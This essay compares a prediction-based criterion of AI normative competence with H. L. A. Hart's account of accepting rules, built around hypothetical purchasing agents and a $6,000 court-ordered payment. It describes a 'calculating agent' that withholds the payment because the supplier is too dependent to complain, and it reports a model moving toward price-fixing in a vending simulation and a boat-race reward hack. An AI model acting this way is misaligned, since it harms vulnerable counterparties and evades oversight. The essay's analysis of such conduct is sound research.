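# Predicting a community's verdicts or accepting its rules: two criteria of normative competence

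## The question and an example

Normative competence is the ability to tell which conduct a community's members will accept and which they will treat as wrong, and to take this into account when acting. The term has become important in artificial intelligence because AI agents, programs that plan and act on their own from a general instruction, increasingly work among people whose rules they have to discover. Some researchers hold that an agent is normatively competent once it can reliably predict a community's verdicts. An older tradition in legal philosophy, led by H. L. A. Hart, holds that taking part in a rule-governed practice also involves accepting its rules.

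A small commercial dispute shows how the two views differ. A court has ordered a large retailer to pay a small supplier $6,000 for goods that the retailer received and never paid for. The retailer has handed its purchasing to an AI agent, with instructions to buy good products cheaply and keep the shelves full. The instructions do not mention court orders. The supplier now asks for its money. The agent's records show that the supplier sells most of what it makes to this retailer.

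Suppose three agents could fill the post. All three correctly predict that withholding the money counts as wrongful. The *calculating agent* withholds it anyway, because it also predicts that the supplier is too dependent on the retailer to complain. The *constrained agent* pays because its developers built it never to do what the community classifies as wrongful. The *accepting agent* pays because it treats the court's order as a reason to pay.

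The setting is close to current business practice. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators that agree binding terms with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). According to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), Walmart's negotiator comes from Pactum, whose website describes how the retailer used it to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Deciding whether a supplier gets paid is a short step from negotiating when. People usually stay involved, but they may not learn of every problem. Duvo.ai, another firm that Modern Retail describes, alerts the retailer's staff when a supplier is angry or rejects too many offers, but a supplier afraid to complain would not trigger such an alert. The calculating agent is plausible too. In a simulated vending business,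 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break US antitrust law and later moved toward similar coordination, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

### Norms, verdicts and sanctions

AI researchers use the word *norm* to mean a public classification of behaviour backed by sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to test how well AI agents pick up unfamiliar rules. It adds that the backing must come from visible sanctions, not from physical obstacles or the agent's own task, so a locked door is not a norm. In the paper's simulated cafes and shops, an agent can always leave through the forbidden door, but a red X then marks the agent for everyone to see. The purchasing agent also has a choice, since the payment software lets it either send the $6,000 or hold it back. Hart's followers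 would object that the definition leaves out the attitude of the people who live by the norm, so it is only a starting point here.

The *classification* is a public division of conduct into acceptable and wrongful, where "wrongful" means open to punishment. A verdict applies it to a particular act. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) use the labels "OK" and "not OK", and stress that these cover almost everything people do. On this account, people's freedom to choose their own books is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous books. A purchasing agent regularly encounters classifications, such as those about how late it may pay an ordinary invoice or whether it may tell one supplier what another charges.

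A *classification institution* is whatever produces a group's shared classification. A court is one, and so is unspoken custom, where nobody announces the verdicts and a newcomer has to watch what others do and what they let pass. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and technology who co-authored both studies just mentioned, gave an example in a 2020 talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*. Under the written rule, a red light means stop. But someone who sees many cars drive through it in the middle of the night, with no other traffic about, might conclude that this is OK. Custom and the written rule then conflict, and the newcomer has to work out which one people follow. The same can happen with late payment, if a trade tolerates delays that its contracts forbid. A court order removes most of that doubt. All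 three agents can easily predict the verdict, so they must differ in some other way.

A *sanction* is any harm that someone imposes in response to conduct the community classifies as wrongful. The examples in Hadfield's talk range from a raised eyebrow to fines, prison and complete exclusion. Most sanctions are subtle. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance and the withdrawal of cooperation, and point out that such signals often don't show which rule the offender broke. Whether a harm is a sanction depends on the reason for it. A supplier that stops delivering to a retailer in protest is imposing a sanction, but one that stops because it has gone bankrupt is not, even though it may hurt the retailer just as much.

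*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that a court may enforce a contract, or private parties may enforce it by cutting off a valuable relationship. The supplier in the example has little use for cutting off the relationship, because it would lose far more than the retailer if the two stopped trading. Going back to court would put the same relationship at risk, and the calculating agent has understood all this.

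People enforce some norms that have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. These are *arbitrary norms*, also called "silly rules" in the research literature. Li and colleagues mention what people wear on their heads, how far they stand from a stranger and which words they consider impolite, and observe that communities punish breaches of such rules as seriously as breaches of rules that prevent real harm. Silly rules can still be useful. In simulations that Hadfield described in her talk, groups with silly rules settled into a stable order more easily and noticed sooner when that order was shifting, because the agents constantly got information about whether others still followed the rules.

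It can be hard for members of a community to tell which of their norms are arbitrary. In September 2020, Hadfield gave the example of the face mask, saying that a year earlier she would have broken a rule by walking outside in one. The order to pay the supplier is plainly not arbitrary, since a small firm needs the $6,000. But the purchasing agent might also work in a trade where every purchase order has to open with a particular greeting, and where suppliers answer slowly when a buyer leaves it out. There is little to know about the greeting except that people expect it, whereas someone could see why the retailer ought to pay its debt without knowing how the trade reacts to those who don't. Arbitrary norms are therefore useful for testing prediction, but they may also make prediction seem a larger part of normative competence than it is.

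### Four things the example keeps apart

In everyday life, the verdict on an act, any sanction for it, the agent's conduct and the agent's attitude to the rule mostly go together, so people rarely need to distinguish them. These four things do not go together in the case of the three purchasing agents.

| | Calculating agent | Constrained agent | Accepting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict it predicts | Withholding is wrongful | Withholding is wrongful | Withholding is wrongful |
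| Role of the likely sanction | Decides the matter | None | None |
| Conduct | Withholds | Pays | Pays |
| Attitude to the order | A source of possible costs | A trigger for a built-in bar | A reason to pay |

Take the verdict and the sanction first. Withholding the money remains wrongful even if nobody ever does anything about it. *NormGym* ties the two together by design. At every step the newcomer's reward is

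R = R_task − λω,

where R_task is what it earns from its own task, ω is 1 if its move broke the norm and 0 if it did not, and λ is the size of the penalty. Every violation brings the penalty, so an agent that avoids sanctions in this world also avoids wrongful acts. In the retailer's world a violation brings a penalty only if someone is able and willing to impose it.

The calculating agent's decision depends on how likely a complaint is, as some invented figures show. Suppose a complaint would cost the retailer $50,000 in all, counting the debt, legal fees and lost goodwill, and the agent puts the chance of a complaint at 2 percent. The expected cost of withholding is then $1,000, well below the $6,000 that the retailer keeps. If the supplier then finds a second large customer and can risk a quarrel, the chance might rise to 30 percent. The expected cost would then be $15,000 and the agent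 would pay, even though the community's verdict on withholding had not changed.

After that change all three agents pay, though their attitudes differ, and an auditor who had only the payment records could not tell which one the retailer was using. To identify the calculating agent, the auditor would have to look at a case where a violation is both profitable and safe, and such cases produce the fewest complaints.

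The constrained agent and the accepting agent are harder to tell apart, because both pay however likely a complaint is. They differ in how they view other people's conduct and in the reasons they can give for paying. Suppose a rival retailer defies a similar order in favour of the same supplier. The constrained agent is barred only from wrongful acts of its own, so the rival's refusal doesn't breach its constraint. The accepting agent treats obeying such orders as a standard that the rival has failed to meet, so it regards the refusal as open to criticism. If the retailer's finance director asks why the money was paid, the accepting agent can cite the order itself, while the constrained agent can cite only the label "wrongful" and the way its developers built it.

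The example requires only that the order play a different role in how each agent reaches its decision, so ascribing an "attitude" to software here does not assume that any of the agents feels anything. The accepting agent also need not approve of the order. It may judge that the court got the case wrong and still treat the order as settling what the retailer has to do. Judging that a rule is justified is *endorsement*, which is more than acceptance in Hart's sense.

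### Two criteria and two questions

The *classification criterion* is the view that an agent is normatively competent if it reliably predicts how a community will classify conduct (and usually which sanctions will follow) and adjusts to those predictions. The *acceptance criterion* is the view that taking part in a practice of rules also requires accepting the rules, which means treating them as standards for one's own conduct and for criticising others.

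The calculating agent does rather well by the first criterion. It foresaw the verdict and the lack of any sanction, and it adjusted its behaviour. Researchers who favour the classification criterion are aware of such cases, and some of them distinguish competence from a second property, *normative compliance*, which means keeping to a community's classifications even where a violation would probably go unpunished. The constrained agent has both properties, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it still lacks anything that matters.

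One question is whether the classification criterion assumes an outsider's attitude to rules. In her 2020 talk, Hadfield introduced the subject with a visitor from Venus, who would wonder what people on Earth think is OK or not OK. The visitor can become very good at answering that question without taking any human rule as a guide for its own life. A buyer at the retailer who asks a colleague whether it is OK to hold back the supplier's money uses much the same words, but normally wants to know what to do. If competence consists in answering the visitor's question well, the definition may assume the visitor's attitude, or it may be neutral, so that insiders and outsiders can meet it equally.

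The other question is whether the criterion is enough for alignment. Alignment means making sure that an AI system's goals, values and behaviour are what people intend. In practice, as Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) put it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it means that AI behaves as intended. Norms matter here because nobody can write down everything they intend. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract, such as a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but it omits exceptions the parties intended, such as excusing delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. When people make contracts, law and culture can supply the missing terms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can use law and culture in the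 same way.

The retailer's instructions have such a gap on court orders, which the law fills with a term. All three agents found the term, but the calculating agent weighed the expected sanction for breaking it against the benefit. An engineer could respond by training agents to predict sanctions better, by adding a prohibition like the constrained agent's, or by trying to build agents more like the accepting agent. Which response alignment requires depends on whether an agent that only predicts a community's rules can be relied on to keep them.

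## Competence as predicting how conduct is classified

The classification criterion began as an account of how people fill gaps like the one in the retailer's instructions. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that AI systems should learn to fill these gaps the same way. Hadfield has since worked with other researchers on a software design for this, and with Hadfield-Menell and a third co-author on a mathematical definition.

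### Filling the gaps in an instruction

In reinforcement learning, developers train an AI system by scoring what it does. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a score to every action in every situation, and developers rarely get it entirely right. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

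Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, because reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts do. The people who write either one cannot think of everything, and spelling out more cases takes time and money. Some things have to be left out of a contract because no court could verify them, or out of a reward function because nobody knows how to teach them to a machine.

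The main example is a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. The room was empty during training, but now a vase of water stands in the robot's path. The reward function doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker who is paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases either, walks around it. She expects that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers would say that her contract contains an implied term about vases, and she finds this term by predicting what the people around her would punish.

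Adding a rule that protects vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's values into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so the machine has to be able to find out what applies where it is. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) likewise considers static documents such as constitutions insufficient, because norms change. Learning what one person prefers is not enough either, because a norm is a durable pattern in a whole group and one member may prefer something else, as the retailer might well prefer to keep the $6,000.

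Prediction alone would not make the robot walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that developers must also get it to give negative weight to actions the community classifies as sanctionable. Courts and business partners supply much of this weight for people, but their penalties are hard to transfer to a machine. People also punish themselves through guilt and shame. The robot's counterpart would be a loss it incurs whenever it predicts that a community would judge an action wrongful.

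This loss depends on the predicted verdict, however unlikely punishment is, so a large enough loss could restrain even the calculating agent. In the court-order example, that agent expected to gain $5,000 by withholding the money, which is the $6,000 debt minus an expected cost of $1,000. If its developers add a loss of $4,000 for any act it predicts to be wrongful, withholding is still worth $1,000, so the agent withholds. If they add a loss of $10,000, it pays. A large enough gain would outweigh any fixed loss, so only an unlimited loss would turn the calculating agent into the constrained one.

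### Finding the institution that people follow

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) points out that the rules people enforce can easily differ from the announced ones, so an agent that wants to know what counts as wrongful also has to know which source of rules to consult. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) designed a component that helps an AI agent find out which source a group follows.

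The researchers tried it in a simulated village called Skymeadow, where villagers harvest fruit and do better as a community if everyone picks the same kind. In each round, one or more Chieftains announce which fruit to pick. The villagers follow fixed policies that the researchers wrote, and they criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. A newcomer run by a language model then arrives, told nothing about the rules except to "be a good citizen".

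With the *normative module*, the newcomer asks whether the community will criticise an action it is considering, and whether a given Chieftain would. If the answers keep matching, the Chieftain is a good guide to what the villagers will criticise. The module tracks this with the weighted majority algorithm, a standard method that gives each Chieftain a weight and reduces it after every wrong prediction. If each error halves the weight, for instance, a Chieftain who has been wrong three times has an eighth of the weight of one who has always been right. The newcomer then picks its fruit according to the sanctions it expects, relying mostly on the Chieftains with the greatest weight.

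Sarkar and colleagues use game theory to explain why a group would follow a Chieftain. A group can sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't cooperate, but many punishment schemes would work, so the members have to settle on one. A public announcement can settle it, provided nobody does better by punishing differently while everyone else follows the announcement. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. In this sense, a Chieftain is authoritative if the villagers' criticism follows what the Chieftain says, even if the advice is unwise or the Chieftain has no right to give it.

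In one experiment, the only Chieftain told everyone to harvest apples, while the villagers picked another fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. A newcomer with the module still picked apples when there was one villager to learn from, but almost stopped when there were five. Without the module, it kept picking a large share of apples despite the criticism. In another experiment, several Chieftains competed and the villagers followed one of them. The newcomer with the module made that Chieftain's preferred choice at least 90 percent of the time. The researchers ran each version only three times, and the results apply to villagers who never change their minds or disagree with each other.

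In a sample conversation from Skymeadow, Chieftain Ophilia has called for apples. The four characters object that the elders taught them to diversify the harvest, and then all four pick bananas. Their stated reason would not help predict this choice, but a newcomer that tracked their behaviour and their criticism would predict it correctly.

However, Sarkar and colleagues' definition of normative competence adds to correct prediction "the capacity and incentive" to punish others and to respond to punishment. In a later definition from the same research group, willingness to comply is a separate property.

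### An exact definition

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give the most precise account of the classification criterion. They describe a community as a game in which several agents act in a shared situation, and what happens next depends only on that situation and on what they do. Three things characterise the community:

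- The *classification scheme* C assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of a situation s and an action a. In symbols, C: S × A → {0, 1}. Here, let 1 mean impermissible.
- The *sanctioning scheme* σ states how each member responds to a violation that he or she observes. It gives probabilities, since the same member may complain on one occasion and keep quiet on another.
- The *equilibrium policy* π* describes what everyone does in each situation, including when they impose sanctions. It is an equilibrium if no member could do better by changing only his or her own behaviour.

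In the court-order case, C assigns 1 to withholding throughout, while σ puts the chance of a complaint at 2 percent at first and 30 percent once the supplier has a second large customer.

A newcomer doesn't know C, σ or π* for certain, so Hadfield and colleagues model its task as a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent makes a series of choices, each of which earns a reward and leads to a new situation with known probabilities. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the Bayes-adaptive version, the agent doesn't know which of several environments it is in. It assigns each a probability, revises these after every observation by the rules of probability, and takes into account that it will learn more later. An action can therefore be worth taking for what it reveals. The reward in this model combines the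 agent's material payoffs with the sanctions it can expect.

Suppose the purchasing agent enters a new trade and doesn't know whether suppliers there regard paying a month late as wrongful. It considers both answers equally likely. Ten invoices will fall due one after another, and each late payment earns the retailer $100 in interest. If late payment is wrongful, each one also brings a sanction that costs $400. (All these figures are invented.)

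On the first invoice alone, paying late has an expected value of

100 − ½ × 400 = −$100,

so it looks like a mistake. But it also reveals the rule. If late payment turns out to be acceptable, the agent can earn another $900 on the remaining nine invoices, and an even chance of that is worth $450. The whole experiment is worth $350. Unless there is a cheaper way to find out, a Bayes-adaptive agent will pay the first invoice late, even though it thinks there is an even chance that this is wrongful.

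Hadfield and colleagues call an agent *ε-normatively competent* if the value it achieves is within ε of what an agent that knows the environment would achieve. The standard applies across a range of possible environments, weighted by likelihood, so doing well in one familiar community is not enough. The table compares the average results of four ways of handling the ten invoices across the two possible environments.

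| Policy | Late payment is wrongful | Late payment is acceptable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule from the start | $0 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Always pays on time | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pays the first invoice late, then adapts | −$300 | $1,000 | $350 |
| Asks a trade association, for a $20 fee | −$20 | $980 | $480 |

If ε is $100, the agent that already knew the rule and the one that asks the trade association are competent, but the experimenter, which falls $150 short, is not. Hadfield and colleagues note that ε has a minimum size where newcomers can discover a rule only by violating it and being sanctioned. In a trade with no association to ask, every newcomer would fall at least $150 short. They conjecture that human communities nevertheless allow high levels of competence, because their norms share a structure that newcomers can learn and many of their institutions are easy to interpret.

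### Learning, forecasting and earning

The same paper also describes normative competence in words, in two ways. Its introduction defines it as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. Later, the paper describes it as the ability to predict classification and punishment, including how a community's norms are likely to change. The first may be called *learning from sanctions*, the second *forecasting* and the formal definition *earning*, and an agent can meet one of the three while failing another.

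The agent that pays its first invoice late is good at learning from sanctions. If the supplier responds by withdrawing a discount, the agent traces the loss to the late payment and pays the other nine invoices on time. Tracing a sanction to its cause can be difficult, because a newcomer sees many things that might have provoked it. Wynn and colleagues describe a community that requires a smiley face in every message, where one member also happens to write in lower case. A competent newcomer would copy the smiley face and ignore the lower case. It has to work out whether a message would still have drawn a sanction if one feature had been different. The purchasing agent correctly identifies the cause of its sanction, but it could not forecast the verdict on its first late payment, and it falls $50 short of the earning standard.

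If a late payment instead earned only $5, an agent that knows the rule would make $25 on average, and one that always pays on time would make $25 less. With ε at $100, that shortfall is small enough for the second agent to count as competent by the formal definition, even though it has never seen a sanction and doesn't know how suppliers classify late payment.

The constrained agent in the court-order case, by contrast, correctly forecasts both the verdict and the 2 percent chance of a complaint, but it fails the earning standard for any ε below $5,000. An agent that knew the environment and cared only about its reward would withhold the money and expect to be $5,000 better off. The accepting agent fails the standard for the same values of ε, while the calculating agent meets it exactly.

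This result depends on the community being less orderly than the formal account assumes. If everyone obeys court orders in equilibrium, by definition no retailer can gain by disobeying one, and the calculating agent would have no reason to withhold. The agent can gain only because sanctions don't protect a supplier that is afraid to complain. Hadfield and colleagues expect such gaps, especially since AI systems may behave in ways that existing enforcement was not designed for, so they require normative compliance as well as competence.

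Forecasting is the most useful of the three versions for comparison with Hart. Learning from sanctions is one way to become a good forecaster, but an agent could also read the law or ask someone. Earning depends on what the agent is rewarded for, so it reflects the agent's goals as well as its knowledge of the norms. The classification criterion, as defined earlier, combines forecasting with some adjustment to the forecast, but it does not specify whether the agent adjusts to the verdict or only to the likely sanction.

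### Members and authorities

Whose verdict an agent has to predict depends on who classifies conduct in the community. Where custom is the only classification institution, the agent has to predict how ordinary members would judge an act. Hadfield and colleagues suggest watching which acts people reliably avoid even though they would benefit from them, or asking people what is allowed. Where a court or a council of elders classifies conduct, the agent has to predict how that body would rule. Hadfield and colleagues think societies come to need such bodies as they grow, because a greater variety of people and behaviour makes custom ambiguous. The body is effective only if members base their own sanctions on its rulings. As long as they do, predicting the members and predicting the body give the same result.

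Predicting the verdicts of different communities can also give opposite results. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes online platforms whose AI moderators enforce a rule against slurs so rigidly that they ban minority users who have reclaimed a slur as an expression of their own identity. Suppose an AI agent is helping one of these users write a post containing the word. It predicts that the platform will judge the post impermissible, but that the other people in the user's forum will accept it and perhaps criticise anyone who objects. Both predictions could be correct, and the agent could still not know which one to act on.

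The agent could decide by comparing the sanctions. A ban is worse for the user than some annoyance in the forum, so the agent would leave the word out. This fits the earning version of competence, but it lets whoever can punish hardest decide what the agent does. An agent with the normative module would instead give the platform's rule little weight in this forum, because the rule poorly predicts what other members criticise. The module learned to ignore a Chieftain whom nobody followed for the same reason. This result depends on who counts as part of the community. If most users elsewhere on the platform support the rule, counting them as peers could reverse the result.

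Some conflicts have a settled solution. As Hadfield and colleagues point out, people belong to many groups at once, and some institutions decide which group may govern what. Under the US Constitution, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not abuse children. An agent that knows this division of authority can tell whose verdict to predict. On the platform, though, forum users may not accept that the company has final authority over how they talk about themselves.

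*Full-Stack Alignment* also speaks of "normatively competent agents", but it says AI moderators should recognise when enforcing a rule fails "tests of mutual justifiability". To do that, a moderator must judge whether the rule is justified in the case at hand, which a forecast of verdicts cannot tell it. The MINT Lab, a research group, moves even further from prediction by using "normative competence" to mean the quality of a model's moral reasoning, whatever verdict the model reaches.

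Hadfield's definition of competence allows a choice between sources. Her chapter *Can AI Be Governed? Only If We Build Normatively Competent AI* (2026) is the last in Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli's *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Shea (2026), reviewing the book, quotes her definition of competence as a "generalizable capacity to read normative information from appropriate sources" at the time of acting. In their joint paper, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell likewise want agents to predict the verdicts of "appropriate" institutions, formal and informal.

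One of that paper's examples shows how much depends on the word "appropriate". A local elected official urges a retailer to stop buying from a supplier because the supplier opposed the official's re-election. If the retailer's purchasing agent took its classifications from anyone in office, it would drop the supplier. In a healthy democracy, it could observe that people don't treat such demands as authoritative, and predicting the community's verdicts would lead it to refuse. But if local businesses had got used to obeying and now avoided any firm that resisted, the same method would lead it to comply. Hadfield and colleagues want AI agents to support democratic limits on official power, so for them a source isn't appropriate just because people follow it. An agent can use prediction to identify the sources people follow, but someone still has to decide whether those are the right ones.

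Their practical proposal is to create *Model Specification Institutions*, new authorities for AI agents to consult. These would use citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries to write standards and answer agents' questions while the agents work. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who takes part. A retailers' association could set up such a body and commit its members' agents to ignoring political pressure when they choose suppliers. A state could run one that confirms whether a court order is valid. In unclear cases, an agent could ask a human jury, or a model that predicts the jury's answer and that people regularly check against real jury decisions.

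Such a body would do for many norms what the trade association did for late payment, and spare the agent a costly experiment. The agent would still have to predict whether suppliers, customers and officials will act on the answers, because if they don't, the body will have no more influence than Ophilia had when she asked for apples.

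## What it is to accept a rule

An agent can predict a community's verdicts only if the community has rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a group has rules only if at least some of its members accept them. Acceptance in his sense requires less than the word suggests.

### Bare heads in church

Hart's standard example is the rule that men take off their hats in church. *Persistent Questions*, the book's opening chapter, compares it with mere habits, such as drinking tea at breakfast or going to the cinema every week. Most members of a group may do all these things regularly, but they regard only baring the head in church as something a man must do.

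One explanation of the difference between a rule and a habit is that a man who keeps his hat on in church can expect to be told off, while someone who skips a usual trip to the cinema can't. Hart agrees that this is usually so, but he thinks it leaves out why people tell the man off. A churchgoer tells him off because he broke the rule. A spectator might regard the rule as a prediction that she will do so, but the churchgoer doesn't.

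In *Sovereign and Subject*, a later chapter, Hart describes how acceptance shows itself:

- Members conform. Most men take off their hats when they enter a church, though a rule can survive some lapses.
- They criticise people who deviate, and put pressure on anyone who is about to.
- They treat this criticism as legitimate. A covered head counts as a good reason for a rebuke, and usually even the man who gets the rebuke sees it that way.
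- They speak of what people "ought" to do and of what is "right" or "wrong", and they apply these words to themselves too.

People who accept a rule use a pattern of behaviour as a standard for everyone. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way, but each of them also has a view about how any player should move it. Hart insists that this attitude is not a feeling, so a man can accept a rule about taking off his hat without feeling compelled when he does it. A group can also have a rule that a minority breaks and rejects. Hart compares asking exactly how many members must accept the rule to asking how many hairs a man can have and still be bald.

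Kaplan (2017), in *Attitude and the Normativity of Law*, illustrates the same contrast with breakfast cereal. Most people eat cereal with milk and a spoon. Someone who sees a friend fill a bowl can predict that she will want the milk, and pass it. If she pours orange juice over the cereal instead, people will merely find it unusual, but if she eats it with her hand, they will think she is doing something she shouldn't. The two regularities differ only in the attitude people take to them. If enough people came to take the same attitude to using milk as they now take to using a spoon, there would be a rule about milk too.

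A person can fake the outward signs of accepting a rule. A man who cares only about his reputation in the parish might take off his hat in church, scold others and talk about what one ought to do. In the posthumous *Postscript* to his book (1994), Hart described acceptance as a "standing disposition" to be guided by a pattern of conduct and to criticise people by it. The churchgoer lacks this disposition, since he would keep his hat on in an empty church. The constrained purchasing agent also lacks it, since the agent doesn't criticise rivals by the standard it follows.

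### Insiders who do not accept

Hart calls the standpoint of someone who accepts a rule the *internal point of view*, and that of someone who doesn't the *external point of view*. In *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), Shapiro argues that "internal" here means "internalised". He rejects the reading, suggested by the names and adopted by several legal philosophers, that everybody inside a group takes the internal point of view.

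His argument relies on the *bad man*, a figure from an 1897 essay by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. The bad man cares about the law only because it lets him predict the consequences of his actions. He lives under the law and must decide how to respond to it, so he is as much an insider as anyone. Hart complained that theories built around the bad man leave out the internal point of view. If the internal point of view were simply an insider's point of view, this complaint would make no sense, because those theories describe an insider in some detail.

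Shapiro distinguishes participants, who have to decide how to act under a rule, from observers, who only study it. Participants may accept the rule or not, and observers may study the members' attitudes or only their behaviour. The invented remarks in the table show how each of these four types might talk about hats.

| Standpoint | Possible remark | Point of view, in Hart's terms |
|---|---|---|
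| Participant who accepts the rule | "You ought to take your hat off." | Internal |
| Participant who does not accept it, such as the bad man | "They'll make a fuss if I keep mine on." | External |
| Observer who describes members' attitudes | "They think it wrong to wear a hat in here." | External |
| Observer who records only behaviour | "Men in hats tend to get frowned at." | "Extreme" external |

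In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart illustrates the extreme external point of view with someone who has watched a traffic signal for a while and says only that the traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. This observer treats the red light as a sign that traffic will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a signal to stop and a reason for stopping. He may become good at predicting which actions bring a hostile reaction, and could even use this to live among the drivers without getting into trouble. But Hart denies that the observer can describe the drivers as having rules or obligations, because he leaves out how they regard their own stopping.

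Hart counted himself among the observers who describe participants' attitudes to rules from outside. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, his best-known critic, doubted that anyone could give an adequate account of the participants' view of law that way. Hart replied in the *Postscript* that a theorist has to understand what accepting a rule is like, but can do so without accepting the rule. For example, an anthropologist can explain why wearing a hat in church shocks people without being shocked herself.

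"External" therefore covers people with very little in common. The anthropologist understands the churchgoers well but has no stake in the rule. The bad man has a stake but wants to know only what will happen to him, and the calculating purchasing agent shares his standpoint. The constrained agent also participates without accepting the rule, but sanctions play no part in its decision, so a participant can fail to accept a rule without being a bad man.

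### The bad man and the puzzled man

Holmes wrote that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". According to *Seeing Tort Law from the Internal Point of View* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2006), he regarded legal duties as only predictions of the sanctions judges will impose. Other theorists also put sanctions at the centre of law. The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin understood laws as orders backed by threats. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that there was, strictly speaking, no law against murder, only a law directing officials to punish murderers.

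Some defenders of such theories say the theories make clear everything the bad man wants to know. Hart asks in *The Variety of Laws* why the law should not be concerned at least as much with the *puzzled man*, who is "willing to do what is required" but needs to be told what that is. Suppose a new buyer at the retailer wants to know whether the firm has to pay the $6,000, and a colleague answers that the chance of a complaint is 2 percent. That answer would satisfy a bad man, but the puzzled buyer still wouldn't know whether the firm has to pay.

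The difference between a fine and a tax matters to the puzzled man but not to the bad man. Suppose one city fines people $100 for parking on a certain street, and another charges a $100 tax for it. The bad man weighs the cost against the convenience and does the same in both cities. The puzzled man might pay the tax and park, but he avoids the street with the fine, because a fine means that parking there is an offence. Hart admits that the distinction can blur when money loses so much value that a fine becomes trivial, because people then pay it cheerfully and stop taking the rule seriously.

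Goldberg and Zipursky connect Holmes's view of duty with his view of tort law, the part of the law that makes people compensate those they injure. Holmes saw tort law as a way of shifting losses from one person to another. If that is all it does, the damages a careless driver pays resemble a charge for the harm, and a driver who wants to know how carefully he must drive can learn little from the law.

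Hart also argues that "obligation" cannot mean a likely sanction. A man who hands his money to a gunman was *obliged* to do it, but nobody would say he had an *obligation* to. Conversely, a man who has to report for military service still has that obligation after he has bribed the police and can be sure of getting away with not reporting. If having an obligation meant being likely to suffer for disobedience, it would be a contradiction to say he still had one. The retailer, on that definition, would hardly have had an obligation to pay while its supplier was afraid to complain, and would have acquired one when the supplier found a second large customer.

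These arguments are stronger against accounts based on predicting sanctions than against accounts based on predicting verdicts. If a lawyer tells the puzzled buyer that a court would order the retailer to pay, the buyer has learned what she wanted to know. Hart replies that a judge still has to decide the case. She cannot find out what the law requires by predicting her own ruling, so she needs the rule as a guide. He also thinks that courts mainly deal with the law's failures, and that the law mostly works by ordinary people finding out what the rules are and applying them to themselves. A theorist could restate all the rules of cricket as instructions to the umpire and the scorer, but this would hide how the players use them.

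Hart's answer shows that a theory of law needs more than forecasts, but a forecast of verdicts could still be useful to the puzzled man. He and the bad man could consult the same forecast. They would differ in what they did next, because only the puzzled man takes "wrongful" as an answer to the question of what to do.

### Accepting without approving

People can accept rules for unimpressive reasons, even though the puzzled man sounds like a model citizen. In *Laws and Morals*, Hart mentions long-term self-interest, concern for others, unthinking tradition and the wish to do what everyone else does. A person may even go on accepting a legal system after deciding that morally she ought not to. Shapiro adds that judges might apply the law simply to earn their salaries.

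Even if self-interest is reason enough to accept a rule, people who accept one for that reason differ from the bad man in what they use self-interest to decide. Suppose a retailer concludes that firms known for obeying court orders do better over the years, and makes obeying them its settled policy. When it could safely keep $6,000 that a court has ordered it to pay, it pays anyway, and it thinks badly of competitors that don't. The bad man decides separately for each order whether disobeying it would be profitable. This difference may not last, since the retailer could give up its policy if business conditions changed. Hart thinks a legal system is most stable when people also believe they are morally bound by it.

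A harder case is a judge who has to apply a city ordinance that fines people for sleeping in parks. She thinks it unjust, because the people who sleep there have nowhere else to go. She still imposes the fines, criticises colleagues who refuse to, and would admit that a colleague could rightly criticise her if she let someone off. She meets Hart's description of acceptance, but the rule she accepts need not be the ordinance itself. As Shapiro explains, Hart thinks that someone who calls a law valid normally expresses acceptance of the *rule of recognition*, the rule by which a legal system's officials identify its laws. The judge has to accept that judges apply whatever ordinances the council has properly passed, but she doesn't have to think any worse of a friend who sleeps in a park.

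She does not *endorse* the ordinance, since that would mean judging it justified. She may endorse the rule of recognition, perhaps because she thinks elected councils should settle such matters, or she may only want to keep her job. We can't tell which from her language, because law and morality share words such as "ought" and "obligation". When she tells a defendant that he has an obligation to pay the fine, she makes a claim about the law and need not believe that he morally ought to pay. She could also decide that the ordinance is law but too unjust to apply, and Hart sees no contradiction in that.

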